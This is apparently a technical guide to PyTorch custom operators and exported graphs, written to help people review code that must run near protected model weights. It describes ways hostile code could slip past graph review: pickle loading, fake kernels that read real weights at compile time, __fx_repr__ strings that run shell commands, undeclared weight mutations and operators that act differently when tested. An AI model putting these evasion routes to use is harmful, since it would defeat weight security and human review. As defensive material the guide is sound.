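# PyTorch custom operators and opaque Python code inside torch.compile and torch.export graphs

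## How PyTorch turns Python code into a graph of operators

PyTorch is an open-source library that researchers use to write, train and run neural networks, mostly from Python. A PyTorch model is an ordinary Python program that does arithmetic on tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a network's inputs, intermediate results and weights (the parameters learned in training). PyTorch can also turn such a program into a graph, which is a list of calls to operators (named functions on tensors) with the surrounding Python removed. Most people make these graphs to run a model faster or to run it on a machine without Python.

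A graph may also help when a researcher needs to run a program on the real weights of a valuable model but has no access to them. The program might be a new attention layer or an experiment on the model's internal activations. Someone else has to run it on the machine that holds the weights, and must decide beforehand whether that is safe. This is hard to judge from Python code, because any line can open a file or a network connection, any import can run more code, and a program can assemble new code while it runs. A graph of two hundred nodes, most of them matrix multiplications and additions, is short enough to read, and a script can check every name in it against a list.

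The demand for such checks comes from work on protecting model weights from the intelligence services of large states. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels for AI developers. A system at Level 5 could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. From Level 4 upwards, the report recommends that developers shrink the attack surface until people can harden, review and test everything that remains, often by hand. It also recommends developing devices like hardware security modules (sealed units that use cryptographic keys without releasing them) with an interface specialised for machine learning. A short list of tensor operators is one candidate for that interface.

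The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from AI developers, judges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach Level 5. It is now writing a standard for that level. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), puts every system with direct access to protected weights inside a "Weight Enclave", where only vetted and signed code may run. It prohibits interactive coding there and requires unreviewed research code to run on confined machines elsewhere on the network. Fine-tuning and interpretability research need the weights, so their code has to run inside the enclave and pass review. An operator graph would be most useful for this code.

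### From a line of Python to a kernel

A very small model is enough to follow the whole route:

```python
class Small(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.linear = torch.nn.Linear(4, 5)

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.linear(x).relu()
```

The linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. When Python runs `self.linear(x)`, the layer's code calls the operator `aten::linear`, and `.relu()` calls `aten::relu`. The `aten` prefix is the namespace for ATen, PyTorch's built-in operator library. Some operators have several versions, called overloads. For example, `aten::add.Tensor` adds two tensors, and `aten::add.Scalar` adds a number to a tensor. When an overload has no name, as with `aten::linear` and `aten::relu`, PyTorch prints it as `default`.

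Each operator has a schema, a declared signature with the types of its arguments and results:

```
aten::linear(Tensor input, Tensor weight, Tensor? bias=None) -> Tensor
aten::relu(Tensor self) -> Tensor
aten::relu_(Tensor(a!) self) -> Tensor(a!)
```

The third line is the in-place version of ReLU. The mark `(a!)` means that the operator overwrites its argument and returns that same memory. A compiler relies on these marks when it reorders or merges calls.

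The code that does the arithmetic is a kernel, and one operator usually has several: one for CPUs, one for NVIDIA GPUs, one that prepares the gradient calculation for training. PyTorch files each kernel under a dispatch key, a label such as `CPU`, `CUDA` or `Autograd`, and a component named the dispatcher chooses among them at every call. For `aten::relu` on a CPU tensor during training, it works like this:

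1. The dispatcher collects the keys that the argument carries, here `CPU` and `Autograd`, and adds any that the current thread has switched on.
2. It takes the key with the highest priority, `Autograd`, and looks up the kernel under that key in the operator's table.
3. The autograd kernel records how to compute the gradient later, masks its own key and calls the dispatcher again.
4. `CPU` now has the highest priority, and the CPU kernel computes the result.

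`aten::linear` takes a longer route because its general-purpose kernel calls other operators to do the arithmetic. For a batch of inputs and a bias, it transposes the weight matrix and calls `aten::addmm`, which multiplies the matrices and adds the bias. That call also goes through the dispatcher.

The dispatcher's tables are stored in the memory of the running process, and a library can add kernels to them when Python imports it. Custom operators, which come from users or outside libraries, get their kernels this way. The code that runs for `aten::relu` therefore depends on which kernels the process has registered.

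### The FX graph

PyTorch stores traced programs as FX graphs. The oldest way to make one is `torch.fx.symbolic_trace`, which runs `forward` on stand-in objects called proxies and records each operation on them. For the small model it gives:

```
graph():
    %x      = placeholder[target=x]
    %linear = call_module[target=linear](args = (%x,))
    %relu   = call_method[target=relu](args = (%linear,))
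    return relu
```

Each line is a node, and there are six kinds of node. The example interpreter in PyTorch's *torch.fx* loops over the nodes and handles each kind differently. The last column of the table below gives the narrower rules that PyTorch's *torch.export IR Specification* (2023) defines for graphs from `torch.export`.

| Kind of node | What happens when it runs | In an exported graph |
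| --- | --- | --- |
| `placeholder` | Takes the next input | Inputs, and also every parameter and buffer |
| `get_attr` | Reads an attribute of the module | Only subgraphs, such as the branches of a conditional |
| `call_function` | Calls the function that the node holds | Only ATen, custom and control-flow operators |
| `call_method` | Finds a method by name on its first argument and calls it | Absent |
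| `call_module` | Calls a submodule | Absent |
| `output` | Returns the result | Exactly one, at the end |

For a reviewer the important row is `call_function`. In plain FX the function can be any Python callable at all, and `os.system`, which runs a shell command, is as valid a target as `torch.relu`. An FX graph on its own is thus no safer than Python. The restriction to operators comes from `torch.export`, which turns the same model into this:

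```
graph():
    %p_linear_weight = placeholder[target=p_linear_weight]
    %p_linear_bias   = placeholder[target=p_linear_bias]
    %x               = placeholder[target=x]
    %linear = call_function[target=torch.ops.aten.linear.default](
                  args = (%x, %p_linear_weight, %p_linear_bias))
    %relu   = call_function[target=torch.ops.aten.relu.default](
                  args = (%linear,))
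    return (relu,)
```

The layer and the method call are gone, and the weights are now inputs. According to PyTorch, the `target` field holds the callable object itself in memory, and the text `torch.ops.aten.relu.default` is only its printed form. Each call node also has metadata giving the shape and type of its result, the layer it came from, and a stack trace to the line of source code. The stack trace helps a reader navigate a large graph, but it doesn't prove anything about the node, because whoever exported the program could have edited the trace.

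### torch.compile and torch.export

PyTorch has two main pipelines that produce such graphs, and they share most of their parts.

A user wraps a model with `torch.compile` and calls it as before. On the first call, the front end, Dynamo, intercepts the function before Python executes it, reads its bytecode (the compact instructions Python translates source code into) and extracts an FX graph. AOTAutograd then rewrites the graph in ATen operators and, for training, derives a second graph for the gradients. Inductor, the usual back end, generates GPU or CPU code from the result. PyTorch stores this code with guards, which are conditions on properties such as an input's shape, and recompiles if a later call violates them. Compilation happens just in time, in the same process as the model and its weights.

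When Dynamo reaches Python code it cannot trace, PyTorch by default runs that code in the ordinary interpreter and starts a new graph afterwards. This is called a graph break. It lets `torch.compile` run programs it can only partly trace, but it also means that there may be arbitrary Python between the graphs.

`torch.export` works ahead of time and has to capture the whole model in one graph, so it stops with an error where `torch.compile` would fall back to Python (PyTorch, *torch.export*, 2025). If it succeeds, it returns an ExportedProgram, which contains the graph, a signature (which inputs are parameters, which buffers the program updates), the parameter values, any constant tensors, and the permitted ranges of the input shapes. A user can save the ExportedProgram as a `.pt2` archive and run it elsewhere. PyTorch promises in its documentation, including that of version 2.13, that the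 graph contains no Python semantics.

The default graph can contain any of roughly 3,000 ATen operators, including those that overwrite their arguments. Calling `run_decompositions` with an empty decomposition table removes mutations and leaves about 2,000 possible operators. With the default table, it breaks large operators into smaller ones until only Core ATen remains, a set of about 180 operators for compilers and back ends. In the small model, `aten::linear` then becomes `aten::permute`, which transposes the weights, and `aten::addmm`. The graph gets longer, but the reviewer has far fewer operators to understand. These counts exclude custom operators, which decomposition generally leaves unchanged.

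torch.export requires extra work from the model's author. In *Ways to use torch.export*, the PyTorch developer ezyang lists four requirements it adds: the model must trace without a graph break, its inputs and outputs must be tensors or simple containers of tensors, the author must declare in advance which dimensions can vary, and the outermost object must be an `nn.Module`. Exporting the more complicated models often meant working around dozens of problems. A language model's tokeniser and sampling strategy do not export at all, because the tokeniser works on strings and the sampling strategy has complicated control flow. Whoever holds the weights needs their own trusted code for those parts.

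An exported graph also records only one path through the Python. In an example from PyTorch's *torch.export Programming Model* (2024), a function takes a tensor `x` and the integer 3, adds 7 to the integer and adds the sum to `x`. The graph contains a single addition, of the constant 10. Similarly, when an ordinary `if` tests a fixed value, the graph keeps only the branch that the tracer followed. This helps security because the omitted branches cannot run later. If a choice depends on the data, the programmer must use an explicit operator such as `torch.cond`, which puts both branches in the graph where a reviewer can see them.

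### Strict and non-strict export

`torch.export` can trace in two ways. In strict mode, Dynamo analyses the bytecode of `forward` symbolically, without executing it. In non-strict mode, the normal Python interpreter runs `forward`, except that PyTorch substitutes fake tensors, which have a shape and a type but no data, and records the operations on them. Any line in `forward` that reads a file or contacts a server therefore runs during non-strict tracing.

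Non-strict mode is now the default. Strict was the default when version 2.2 introduced the option, according to the forum thread *Meaning of strict=False in torch.export.export*, but PyTorch had changed this by version 2.9. The signature in PyTorch's *torch.export API Reference* (2025), last updated in April 2026, has `strict=False`. The *Programming Model* page is out of date and still gives strict as the default. The latest release is version 2.15, which PyTorch (2026) announced on 28 October. `help(torch.export.export)` prints the default for the installed version.

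The developers changed it for convenience, because Dynamo does not support every Python feature. They argue that for most models, the extra guarantees of strict mode make no difference to whether the graph is correct. That argument concerns honest mistakes. Strict mode seems the better choice against a hostile author because it does not execute `forward`, but its protection is limited. `torch.export` needs a module object, so Python must first import the author's file and run the constructor, and either step can run arbitrary Python code.

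Export in both modes should therefore run on a machine that has no valuable weights and no access to any. The parameters are inputs to the graph and the tracer never reads their values, so the researcher can export the model with random weights of the right shapes. The researcher then gives the graph to the people who hold the real weights, and they supply those weights as inputs.

### Four times at which the author's code can run

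Moving the export elsewhere takes care of tracing. The author's code has three later opportunities to run.

| Time | What PyTorch is doing | Example of the author's code running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing | Building the model and recording its operations | A line in `forward` that opens a network connection |
| Compilation | Transforming the graph and generating machine code | A custom operator's fake kernel, which computes output shapes |
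| Loading | Rebuilding the program from a file | A function call hidden in the file's pickle data |
| Execution | Computing on real inputs and real weights | A custom operator that passes its tensor to NumPy |

During compilation, PyTorch often has to work out the shapes of results again. For an ATen operator, it uses its own code. For a custom operator, it calls the fake kernel supplied by the operator's author, usually a Python function. If the holders of the weights compile the graph themselves, they don't have to trust somebody else's machine code, but they still have to trust this function unless they have replaced or reviewed it.

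Loading an exported program can be dangerous because `torch.export.load` uses pickle internally. Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and a pickle file can name functions for Python to call as it rebuilds the objects. PyTorch warns users never to load data from an untrusted source. A reviewer who loads a program to check its graph for harmful code may run that code before seeing the graph.

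PyTorch's *Programming Model* defines an operator `mylib::sin` whose body converts a tensor to a NumPy array, takes the sine and converts the result back. The exported graph contains one node for the operator, `torch.ops.mylib.sin.default`, and none of the three lines of Python in its body. The node would look the same if the body also wrote the tensor to disk.

### Three claims about a graph

Someone who calls an exported graph safe may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

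- The graph names only known operators. A reviewer can establish this from the graph alone, by comparing the target of every node, including those in subgraphs, with an operator allowlist (an explicit list of what the graph may contain). For the small model the list needs two entries. PyTorch's own rules for exported graphs are too loose to serve as one, because they admit any registered custom operator, and PyTorch defines that as an operator registered in the running copy of PyTorch, whoever wrote it.

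- Each name runs the expected code. No inspection of the graph can show this, since the kernels are elsewhere. There is no way to extract a custom operator's native code and embed it in the exported program, as ezyang explains, so the machine that runs the program has to link the same operator again. (Kernels that users write in Triton, a language for GPU code, are an exception: PyTorch can compile those and package the binary.) The evidence has to come from the installed software and from the dispatcher's tables in the process that will do the work.

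- The permitted operators are harmless. This is a judgement about what operators do, separately and in sequence. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which a compromised host arranges small authorised operations into a channel that carries data out. They suggest two defences: firmware that accepts only an approved sequence of operations, or a restriction to fused kernels, larger units that somebody has verified both singly and in combination. An allowlist of individual names provides neither.

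## Registering a custom operator with torch.library

Many research models use more than ATen operators, which makes their graphs harder to check against a list. A team may have written its own attention kernel in CUDA or depend on a library that computes in NumPy. PyTorch's `torch.library` module turns such code into an operator with its own name, mainly through the Python decorator `custom_op`. PyTorch's *Custom Operators* (2025) suggests the decorator for calls to C, C++ or CUDA code, which Dynamo generally cannot handle, and for Python functions that the tracer has trouble with. PyTorch's *torch.library* (2022) gives two reasons to use it, one of which is to prevent the tracer "from peeking inside your function".

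The details below describe version 2.13. On any other version, `inspect.getsource(torch.library.custom_op)` prints the code that the installed copy runs.

### From a Python function to an operator

PyTorch's standard example computes a sine in NumPy. Slightly condensed, it reads:

```python
@torch.library.custom_op("mylib::numpy_sin", mutates_args=())
def numpy_sin(x: Tensor) -> Tensor:
    result = np.sin(x.cpu().numpy())
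    return torch.from_numpy(result).to(x.device)
```

When Python reaches this definition, usually while importing the author's file, the decorator does four things, as PyTorch's source code shows:

1. It reads the type hints and infers the schema `(Tensor x) -> Tensor`. An author can pass a schema string instead, but PyTorch advises against this because people easily get it wrong.
2. It splits the name at `::` into a namespace and an operator name. PyTorch asks authors to use their project's name as the namespace, but does not verify who is using it. If an earlier `custom_op` call created an operator with the same full name, the new operator replaces it.
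3. It defines the operator in the dispatcher and adds entries for a fake kernel and for gradients, which the author can fill in later.
4. It files the function's body as a kernel. With `device_types="cpu"` the body goes under the `CPU` key. Without `device_types`, as here, it goes under `CompositeExplicitAutograd`, which makes it the default for all devices.

From then on, `numpy_sin` refers to the operator, and every call to it goes through the dispatcher. Because of the replacement in step 2, the function body that runs for a given operator name can depend on the order in which a process imports its libraries.

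The arguments can be tensors, numbers, Booleans, strings, data types and devices. Flat lists of tensors, numbers or Booleans are also allowed, as are optional arguments and objects of certain registered classes. The results can only be tensors, lists of tensors, numbers or Booleans.

### What the node records

Before PyTorch can trace the operator, the author has to add a fake kernel, which here needs only the line `return torch.empty_like(x)`. A model that returns `numpy_sin(x)` then exports to this graph:

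```
graph():
    %x         = placeholder[target=x]
    %numpy_sin = call_function[target=torch.ops.mylib.numpy_sin.default](
                     args = (%x,))
    return (numpy_sin,)
```

As with `mylib::sin` earlier, the node holds the operator's name and arguments but not its body. The shape and data type in the node's metadata come from the fake kernel. Inductor does not compile the body either. It calls the function unchanged, so the Python body runs in the process that holds the weights, with all of that process's permissions.

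PyTorch doesn't limit what the operator's body does. The body can import modules, start other programs or read environment variables. It can also count its calls or look up the machine's name, and behave differently when it runs alongside real weights, so a clean test run on a reviewer's laptop is weak evidence about what the operator will do later. The only solid evidence is the source code of the body and everything it calls.

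Constant arguments also need to be read, because a string passed to an operator could be a harmless option, a file path or Python code that the operator's body passes to `exec`. The string appears in the node, but a script that compares only the `target` field with an allowlist would treat all three calls alike.

A schema lists which tensors an operator changes but has no notation for other side effects, such as file or network access. In PyTorch 2.13, an author can declare that an operator has effects by calling its `register_effect` method, but can also hide an effect by not calling it.

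### Four kinds of operator

Authors do have to declare how their operator treats memory. With version 2.13, PyTorch added a guide that sorts custom operators into four kinds:

| Kind | Typical schema | What the author promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | `(Tensor x) -> Tensor` | The operator changes no input. Its results are new tensors that share no memory with the inputs or each other. |
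| In-place | `(Tensor(a!) x, Tensor y) -> Tensor(a!)` | It changes only its first argument and returns that same tensor. |
| `out=` | `(Tensor x, *, Tensor(a!) out) -> Tensor(a!)` | It writes its results into tensors that the caller supplies by keyword, never reads their old contents, and returns them in order. |
| Mutable | `(Tensor(a!) x, Tensor y) -> ()` | It changes the arguments that the author has named, and returns neither these nor anything that shares memory with an input. |

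The author chooses the kind through `mutates_args`, which lists the arguments that the body overwrites. The in-place and `out=` kinds also need a tag. PyTorch recommends functional operators wherever possible. For the in-place and `out=` kinds, PyTorch can derive the fake kernel from the schema, so a reviewer normally has one less function to read. An author who doesn't know what a third-party function overwrites can set `mutates_args="unknown"`, and PyTorch then assumes that the function changes every input.

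The compiler depends on these promises. In a step called functionalization, it rewrites a program that overwrites tensors into one that only creates new ones, and for that it has to know exactly which calls change which memory. Suppose that an author registers this operator:

```python
@torch.library.custom_op("mylib::total", mutates_args=())   # false
def total(x: Tensor) -> Tensor:
    s = x.sum()
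    x.mul_(2)        # doubles the input in place
    return s
```

A program computes `a = x.sin()`, then `s = total(a)`, then `b = a + 1`. In ordinary Python, `b` is 2·sin(x) + 1 because `total` doubles `a` in place. The compiler assumes that `total` does not modify `a`, so it may compute `b` before the call or merge the sine and the addition into a single GPU kernel. In both cases `b` is sin(x) + 1. PyTorch calls this behaviour undefined because the result depends on optimisations that can change with the input's shape, the hardware or the PyTorch version.

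An undeclared mutation can also make gradients wrong without raising an error. Autograd uses each tensor's version counter to detect whether a value it saved for the gradient calculation has been overwritten. PyTorch increments the counter for a declared mutation, but if the operator's body writes to the tensor's memory through NumPy and the mutation is undeclared, the counter stays the same and autograd cannot detect the overwrite.

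A false declaration can also hide changes to a model's weights. A custom operator that takes a weight as an argument receives the real tensor and can overwrite it. PyTorch uses declared mutations to work out which buffers and parameters to list as updated in the program's signature, so an operator that falsely declares `mutates_args=()` could alter a layer for every later user of that process without the signature showing an update.

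### Results that share memory with inputs

PyTorch reminded authors in its 2.9 release notes that a custom operator must not return a tensor that shares storage with an input. The rule applies to operators registered from Python or C++. For example, an operator can't return its argument `x` directly or return `x.view(-1)`, a flattened view of the same memory. Adding `.clone()` to the result fixes both cases.

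A third example operator either overwrites `x` and returns it or returns a new tensor, depending on a flag. No single schema can describe both behaviors, so the author has to split the operator in two and choose between them in ordinary Python.

Before PyTorch 2.9, some operators that broke the rule still gave correct results under `torch.compile`. From 2.9 on, they may give wrong results without a warning. PyTorch's developers don't consider this a bug, because the behaviour was always undefined. However, version 2.13 lets an operator return its first argument if the operator has the in-place tag and overwrites that argument. A reviewer who approves a custom operator should also record the PyTorch version, because an upgrade can change a graph's results even when none of its nodes have changed.

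PyTorch checks some of these promises. If the author supplies a schema by hand, `custom_op` compares its mutation marks with `mutates_args` and raises an error when they differ. This catches slips, but not an error the author repeats in both. After each call to the body, `custom_op`'s wrapper checks whether an in-place operator has returned its first argument, and whether a functional or mutable operator has returned memory it shouldn't. The wrapper doesn't check whether the body wrote to an input, but the separate testing tool `opcheck` does, on sample inputs.

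### Kernels for other devices

`register_kernel` adds a separate implementation of an existing operator for one device type. This is optional for `numpy_sin`, whose default implementation already works on every device type. An operator with only a CPU kernel needs a GPU kernel registered this way before it can run on a GPU.

PyTorch doesn't require an operator's default body and its device-specific kernels to return the same result. In an example from the PyTorch documentation, the default body of `mylib::f` returns a zero. The example then registers a CPU kernel that returns a one, and the same call on the same input prints a one. In a graph, the node would be `torch.ops.mylib.f.default` before and after the registration. Registering a second kernel for the same device this way replaces the first without an error.

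A reviewer therefore has to know which device the graph will run on and read the kernel for that device. Testing an operator's CPU kernel does not verify its CUDA kernel. Reading the operator's definition alone is not enough, because a kernel can be registered in a different file or package.

### Gradient formulas

PyTorch cannot differentiate a body that it does not trace. If the operator has to work in training, the author supplies a formula with `register_autograd`:

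```python
def setup_context(ctx, inputs, output):
    ctx.save_for_backward(inputs[0])

def backward(ctx, grad):
    (saved,) = ctx.saved_tensors
    return torch.cos(saved) * grad

numpy_sin.register_autograd(backward, setup_context=setup_context)
```

The first function runs during the forward pass and saves the values needed to compute the gradient. The second runs during the backward pass and here multiplies the incoming gradient by cos(x). PyTorch requires both to be traceable, so they cannot read raw memory addresses or depend on global state. When `torch.compile` builds the gradient graph, it traces `backward`, and the cosine and multiplication appear in the graph as ordinary ATen nodes. PyTorch does not support registering a gradient formula for an operator that overwrites its inputs.

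Some gradient code is not traceable, for instance because it calls a hand-written CUDA kernel. PyTorch advises authors to put that code into a second custom operator and call it from `backward`. The developers' post *Custom Ops Under torch.compile* has an example. Its forward operator, `demo::sin_op_v2`, calls another operator, `demo::kernel_fwd`, which returns both the sine and the cosine. Its `backward` function calls `demo::kernel_bwd`, which multiplies the gradient by the saved cosine. (`kernel_bwd` would need a fake kernel of its own before AOTAutograd could trace it.)

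Training this model runs three of the author's operators, but only two can appear in the graphs: `sin_op_v2` in the forward graph and `kernel_bwd` in the gradient graph. `kernel_fwd` runs inside `sin_op_v2` and leaves no node, so an allowlist check on the graphs would miss it even if the list banned it.

Even `kernel_bwd` does not appear in an exported program, because `torch.export` normally records only the forward pass. If the holders of the weights fine-tune a model from that graph, autograd calls whatever `backward` function the installed library has registered, and no node in the graph refers to it. They therefore have to review the backward formula as well as the operator's body when fine-tuning. If they are only running inference, they can turn gradients off with `torch.no_grad()`, and then neither `setup_context` nor `backward` runs.

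### Registration from C++

Libraries with native kernels usually register them in C++:

```cpp
TORCH_LIBRARY(mylib, m) {
  m.def("fast_sin(Tensor x) -> Tensor");
}
TORCH_LIBRARY_IMPL(mylib, CPU, m) {
  m.impl("fast_sin", &fast_sin_cpu);
}
```

The first block defines the operator and its schema, and the second registers the C++ function `fast_sin_cpu` under the `CPU` key. Python loads the compiled library with `torch.ops.load_library` or by importing an extension module. The operating system then runs the library's start-up code, which registers the operator. A malicious library can therefore run code before any graph calls it.

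In a graph, the operator appears as `torch.ops.mylib.fast_sin.default`, which doesn't show whether its body is Python or machine code. A reviewer can read Python source as installed, but for a native library someone has to review the C++ and then either build the binary from it or confirm that the installed binary came from that source.

The Python class `torch.library.Library` is a direct binding to the same C++ interface. A developer opens a namespace as `DEF` to create it, as `IMPL` to add kernels to existing operators, or as `FRAGMENT` to add new operators to a namespace that may belong to someone else. `custom_op` uses `FRAGMENT`. Any package the process imports can therefore add an operator to `mylib`, so an allowlist should name exact operators and overloads, never a whole namespace.

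Operators registered through `Library` or in C++ do not get the checks that `custom_op` makes after each call, and they may need separate gradient code. In the replies to *Custom Ops Under torch.compile*, a user describes an operator composed entirely of ATen operators. It worked with autograd on every device until the user added a fast kernel for one device, where the backward pass then failed. A developer explained that autograd can track the ATen operators only when they run, so whoever adds the fast kernel must also write the gradient formula.

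### Triton kernels that the compiler can see

Much custom GPU code is now written in Triton, for which PyTorch offers the `triton_op` decorator as an alternative to `custom_op`. The decorated function may call only Triton kernels and operators that PyTorch understands, and each kernel must go through `wrap_triton`. Unlike with `custom_op`, the compiler can then trace into the function and optimise the kernels together with the surrounding code.

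The second wrapper is necessary because non-strict export, like the tracing tool `make_fx`, works by watching calls to the dispatcher, and launching a Triton kernel does not involve the dispatcher. In PyTorch's example a function adds two vectors of length three, and `make_fx` records roughly this, with some arguments left out:

```
buffer = torch.ops.aten.empty_like.default(x)
triton_kernel_wrapper_mutation(
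    kernel_idx=0, grid=[(1, 1, 1)],
    kwargs={'in_ptr0': x, 'in_ptr1': y, 'out_ptr': buffer, ...})
```

The second call is a higher-order operator, which takes a function or a graph as an argument. The graph shows which tensors the kernel receives, which one it writes to and how many copies of it run, but it doesn't contain the kernel's code. `kernel_idx=0` is a position in a table that PyTorch keeps in process memory, so a reviewer has to look up the kernel there or in the author's source. Since version 2.9, PyTorch can also save the functional form of this node in an exported program. An exported `triton_op` may appear as wrapper nodes like this one or as a single node with the operator's name, depending on the version and the decompositions applied, so a checking script has to handle both.

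| Route | What the body can contain | What the compiler sees | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triton kernel called directly | A Triton kernel | The kernel, under `torch.compile` | By default for Triton code, because it is simplest |
| `triton_op` with `wrap_triton` | PyTorch operators and Triton kernels | The operators and the kernels | When the code must also behave like a built-in operator, for example with tensor subclasses |
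| `custom_op` | Any Python, including calls to native code | One opaque node | When the code calls C++, CUDA or another library, or the tracer cannot handle it |

A reviewer should prefer a version of the model in plain ATen operators if it is fast enough, then Triton, then `custom_op`. A Triton kernel runs on the GPU and cannot open a file or a network connection, but it works with memory addresses. The kernel in PyTorch's example computes `mask = offsets < n_elements` and passes the mask to every load and store, so that no copy of the kernel reads or writes past the end of a vector. Without the mask, or with a deliberately wrong offset, a kernel could read other data in the same GPU process, which may include the weights. These kernels are usually short enough to check each address calculation. The reviewer should also read the Python around them, because `triton_op` accepts an ordinary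 Python function and the author is responsible for following the restriction on its contents.

### Arguments that are not tensors

Custom operators can also take Python objects whose class has been registered with `register_opaque_type`. The *Opaque Objects* note in PyTorch's source code distinguishes two kinds of such objects.

A *reference type* is for objects with changing internal state, such as a queue or a cache. The object must be an input to the graph, and the compiler treats it and any tensors it holds as a black box. A *value type* is for constants, such as a small configuration object. The compiler normally writes the value into the graph and recompiles if a later call passes an unequal one. With `hoist=True`, the value becomes an input to the compiled graph instead. Python enumerations are always value types.

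When operators share an object of a reference type, data can pass between them without appearing in the graph's edges, which reviewers tend to rely on to show all data movement. One operator can store a tensor in the object, and another can take it out later, perhaps in a different run. The graph shows only that both operators received the same object.

The classes also bring more of the author's code into the process:

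| Code in or attached to the class | When PyTorch runs it |
| --- | --- |
| `__eq__` (value types) | When it checks whether compiled code is still valid for a new call |
| `__hash__` (value types) | During tracing, to cache the results of fake kernels |
| `__fx_repr__` (value types) | When it generates Python code for the graph |
| `guard_fn` (reference types, optional) | On each call, to get a list of values to compare with the earlier ones |
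| Members marked `USE_REAL` | At compile time, on the real object, to write the result into the graph as a constant |

The riskiest entry is `__fx_repr__`. It returns a string that should rebuild the object, such as `Config(scale=2)`, and a dictionary of the names the string uses. PyTorch inserts the string into the Python code generated from the graph. It checks the types of both values but not what the string does when Python evaluates it, so the expression could import `os` and run a shell command. A reviewer who finds an opaque argument has to read the whole class and any subclasses, because PyTorch accepts instances of a subclass wherever the registered class is allowed.

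Since PyTorch 2.12, custom operators can also take ProcessGroup objects (PyTorch, 2026). A ProcessGroup represents a set of processes, often on different machines, that exchange tensors through collective operations such as summing a gradient across all the processes. Before 2.12, a custom operator had to take the group's name as a string and look up the group in a global registry. PyTorch's built-in collectives now accept either the object or the name.

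Either argument is a sign that the operator can send tensors to other processes. The graph does not identify those processes, so a reviewer also needs to know how the running job configured the group. For a built-in collective, the group and its configuration together show where the data goes. A custom operator, however, may ignore the group it receives, or open its own network connection without taking a group as an argument.

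## Writing and testing a fake kernel

For `numpy_sin`, the fake kernel that gives the tracer the shape of the result was a single line. Other operators need more thought.

### Tracing without data

PyTorch traces code using FakeTensors, which hold no data but record a tensor's shape, data type, device and strides (the distances in memory between neighbouring elements). A 32-bit weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 occupies 268 MB of GPU memory, while its fake version needs none. PyTorch's *Fake tensor* (2023) explains that running the real operations just to learn the sizes of their results would be slow, would use GPU memory during compilation and could overwrite existing tensors.

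FakeTensors build on PyTorch's `meta` device, whose tensors also have no data. When traced code multiplies two FakeTensors, three things happen:

1. PyTorch treats them as meta tensors and runs the multiplication's meta kernel, which allocates an output of the right shape without computing anything.
2. It works out which device the real result would be on.
3. It returns a new FakeTensor with that shape and device, and the tracer stores it in the node's metadata.

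PyTorch can't derive a meta kernel from a body written in NumPy or CUDA. If it passed a FakeTensor to the real kernel, the kernel would follow a pointer to data that doesn't exist, and the process might crash. For operators without a meta kernel, PyTorch can fall back to running the real operator on tensors full of zeros. This fallback is off by default for custom operators because an operator that uses its input data as indices could crash. Leaving it off also helps a reviewer, since the fallback would run the operator's real body during tracing.

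A tracer therefore needs a fake kernel to continue tracing past an opaque operator. *Custom Ops Under torch.compile* demonstrates this with a sine kernel that has no meta implementation. When the model calls the kernel through `torch.autograd.Function`, an older interface for custom gradients, Dynamo can't determine the output's shape and splits the model into two graphs. Dynamo produces a single graph when the model uses `custom_op` with a fake kernel instead.

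A C++ library can register its own meta kernel instead. Tracing then runs native code, and there is no Python function to read.

### A linear layer

PyTorch's documentation for version 2.13 uses a linear layer as its example. The operator, `mylib::custom_linear`, takes an input, a weight matrix and a bias, and its body is only a placeholder that raises `NotImplementedError`. A fake kernel that makes the same checks as the one in the documentation is:

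```python
@custom_linear.register_fake
def _(x, weight, bias):
    batch, n_in = x.shape              # fails unless x has two dimensions
    n_out, n_weight = weight.shape
    assert n_in == n_weight and bias.shape == (n_out,)
    assert weight.device == x.device
    return x @ weight.t() + bias
```

The fake kernel takes the same arguments as the operator. Suppose `x` is 2 by 3, `weight` is 3 by 3 and `bias` has three elements. The assertions pass, the transposed weight is still 3 by 3, and multiplying `x` by it gives a 2-by-3 result. Adding the bias doesn't change the shape. On FakeTensors, the last line works out shapes without doing the real calculation. `x.new_empty(x.shape[0], weight.shape[0])` would give the same shape.

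### When the output size depends on the data

Some operators return results whose size depends on the values in the input. In PyTorch's second example, `custom_nonzero` returns the positions of the nonzero elements. For the input `[0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0]` these are positions 1 to 4, so the result is 4 by 1. Another input of the same length could give anything from zero to six rows.

A fake kernel has no values to count, so it asks PyTorch for a symbol to stand for the unknown number:

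```python
@torch.library.register_fake("mylib::custom_nonzero")
def _(x):
    ctx = torch.library.get_ctx()
    nnz = ctx.new_dynamic_size()
    return x.new_empty([nnz, x.dim()], dtype=torch.int64)
```

`get_ctx()` works only inside a fake kernel. The number of columns is `x.dim()`, here 1, because each position needs one coordinate per dimension of the input. The number of rows appears in the graph's metadata as a symbol such as `u0`, and PyTorch uses that symbol to express the shapes of later results. If the model's Python code then checks whether there are more than three rows, the tracer has no number to compare, and `torch.export` stops with an error.

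The author can set lower and upper bounds on the new size, which the compiler relies on. The author is responsible for making sure the real kernel respects these bounds. According to PyTorch's *fake_impl.py*, the easiest way is to add an assertion to the real kernel.

### Which rules PyTorch enforces

According to PyTorch's documentation, the code in a fake kernel must consist only of PyTorch operations and must not directly access any tensor's storage or data.

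PyTorch largely enforces the rule about data, because a FakeTensor has none. Converting one to NumPy or requesting its memory address raises an error. Native code that breaks the rule may crash the process.

Authors are expected to follow the rule about operations, but PyTorch does not enforce it. A fake kernel in Python is an ordinary function that PyTorch calls without a sandbox. It can open a file or start another program, and tracing continues as normal if it then returns a tensor of a plausible shape.

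A determined author can also get around the rule about data. During `torch.compile`, the real weights are in the same process as the fake kernel. PyTorch has a context manager, `unset_fake_temporarily`, that switches ordinary tensor arithmetic back on. The source code of PyTorch 2.6 also contains a helper, `try_convert_fake_to_real`, that finds the real memory behind a FakeTensor and copies out the values. A hostile fake kernel could probably combine the two to read a weight at compile time. It could also use Python's garbage collector to search the process for tensors. Holders of the weights who compile a graph in the same process as the weights need to review the fake kernel as carefully as the operator's body.

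### What a fake kernel tells a reviewer

The fake kernel runs while PyTorch traces the program, and the real kernel runs later on real data. PyTorch stores the two functions separately and doesn't derive either from the other. Their only connection is that the real kernel's output should match the fake kernel's output in shape, strides, data type and device.

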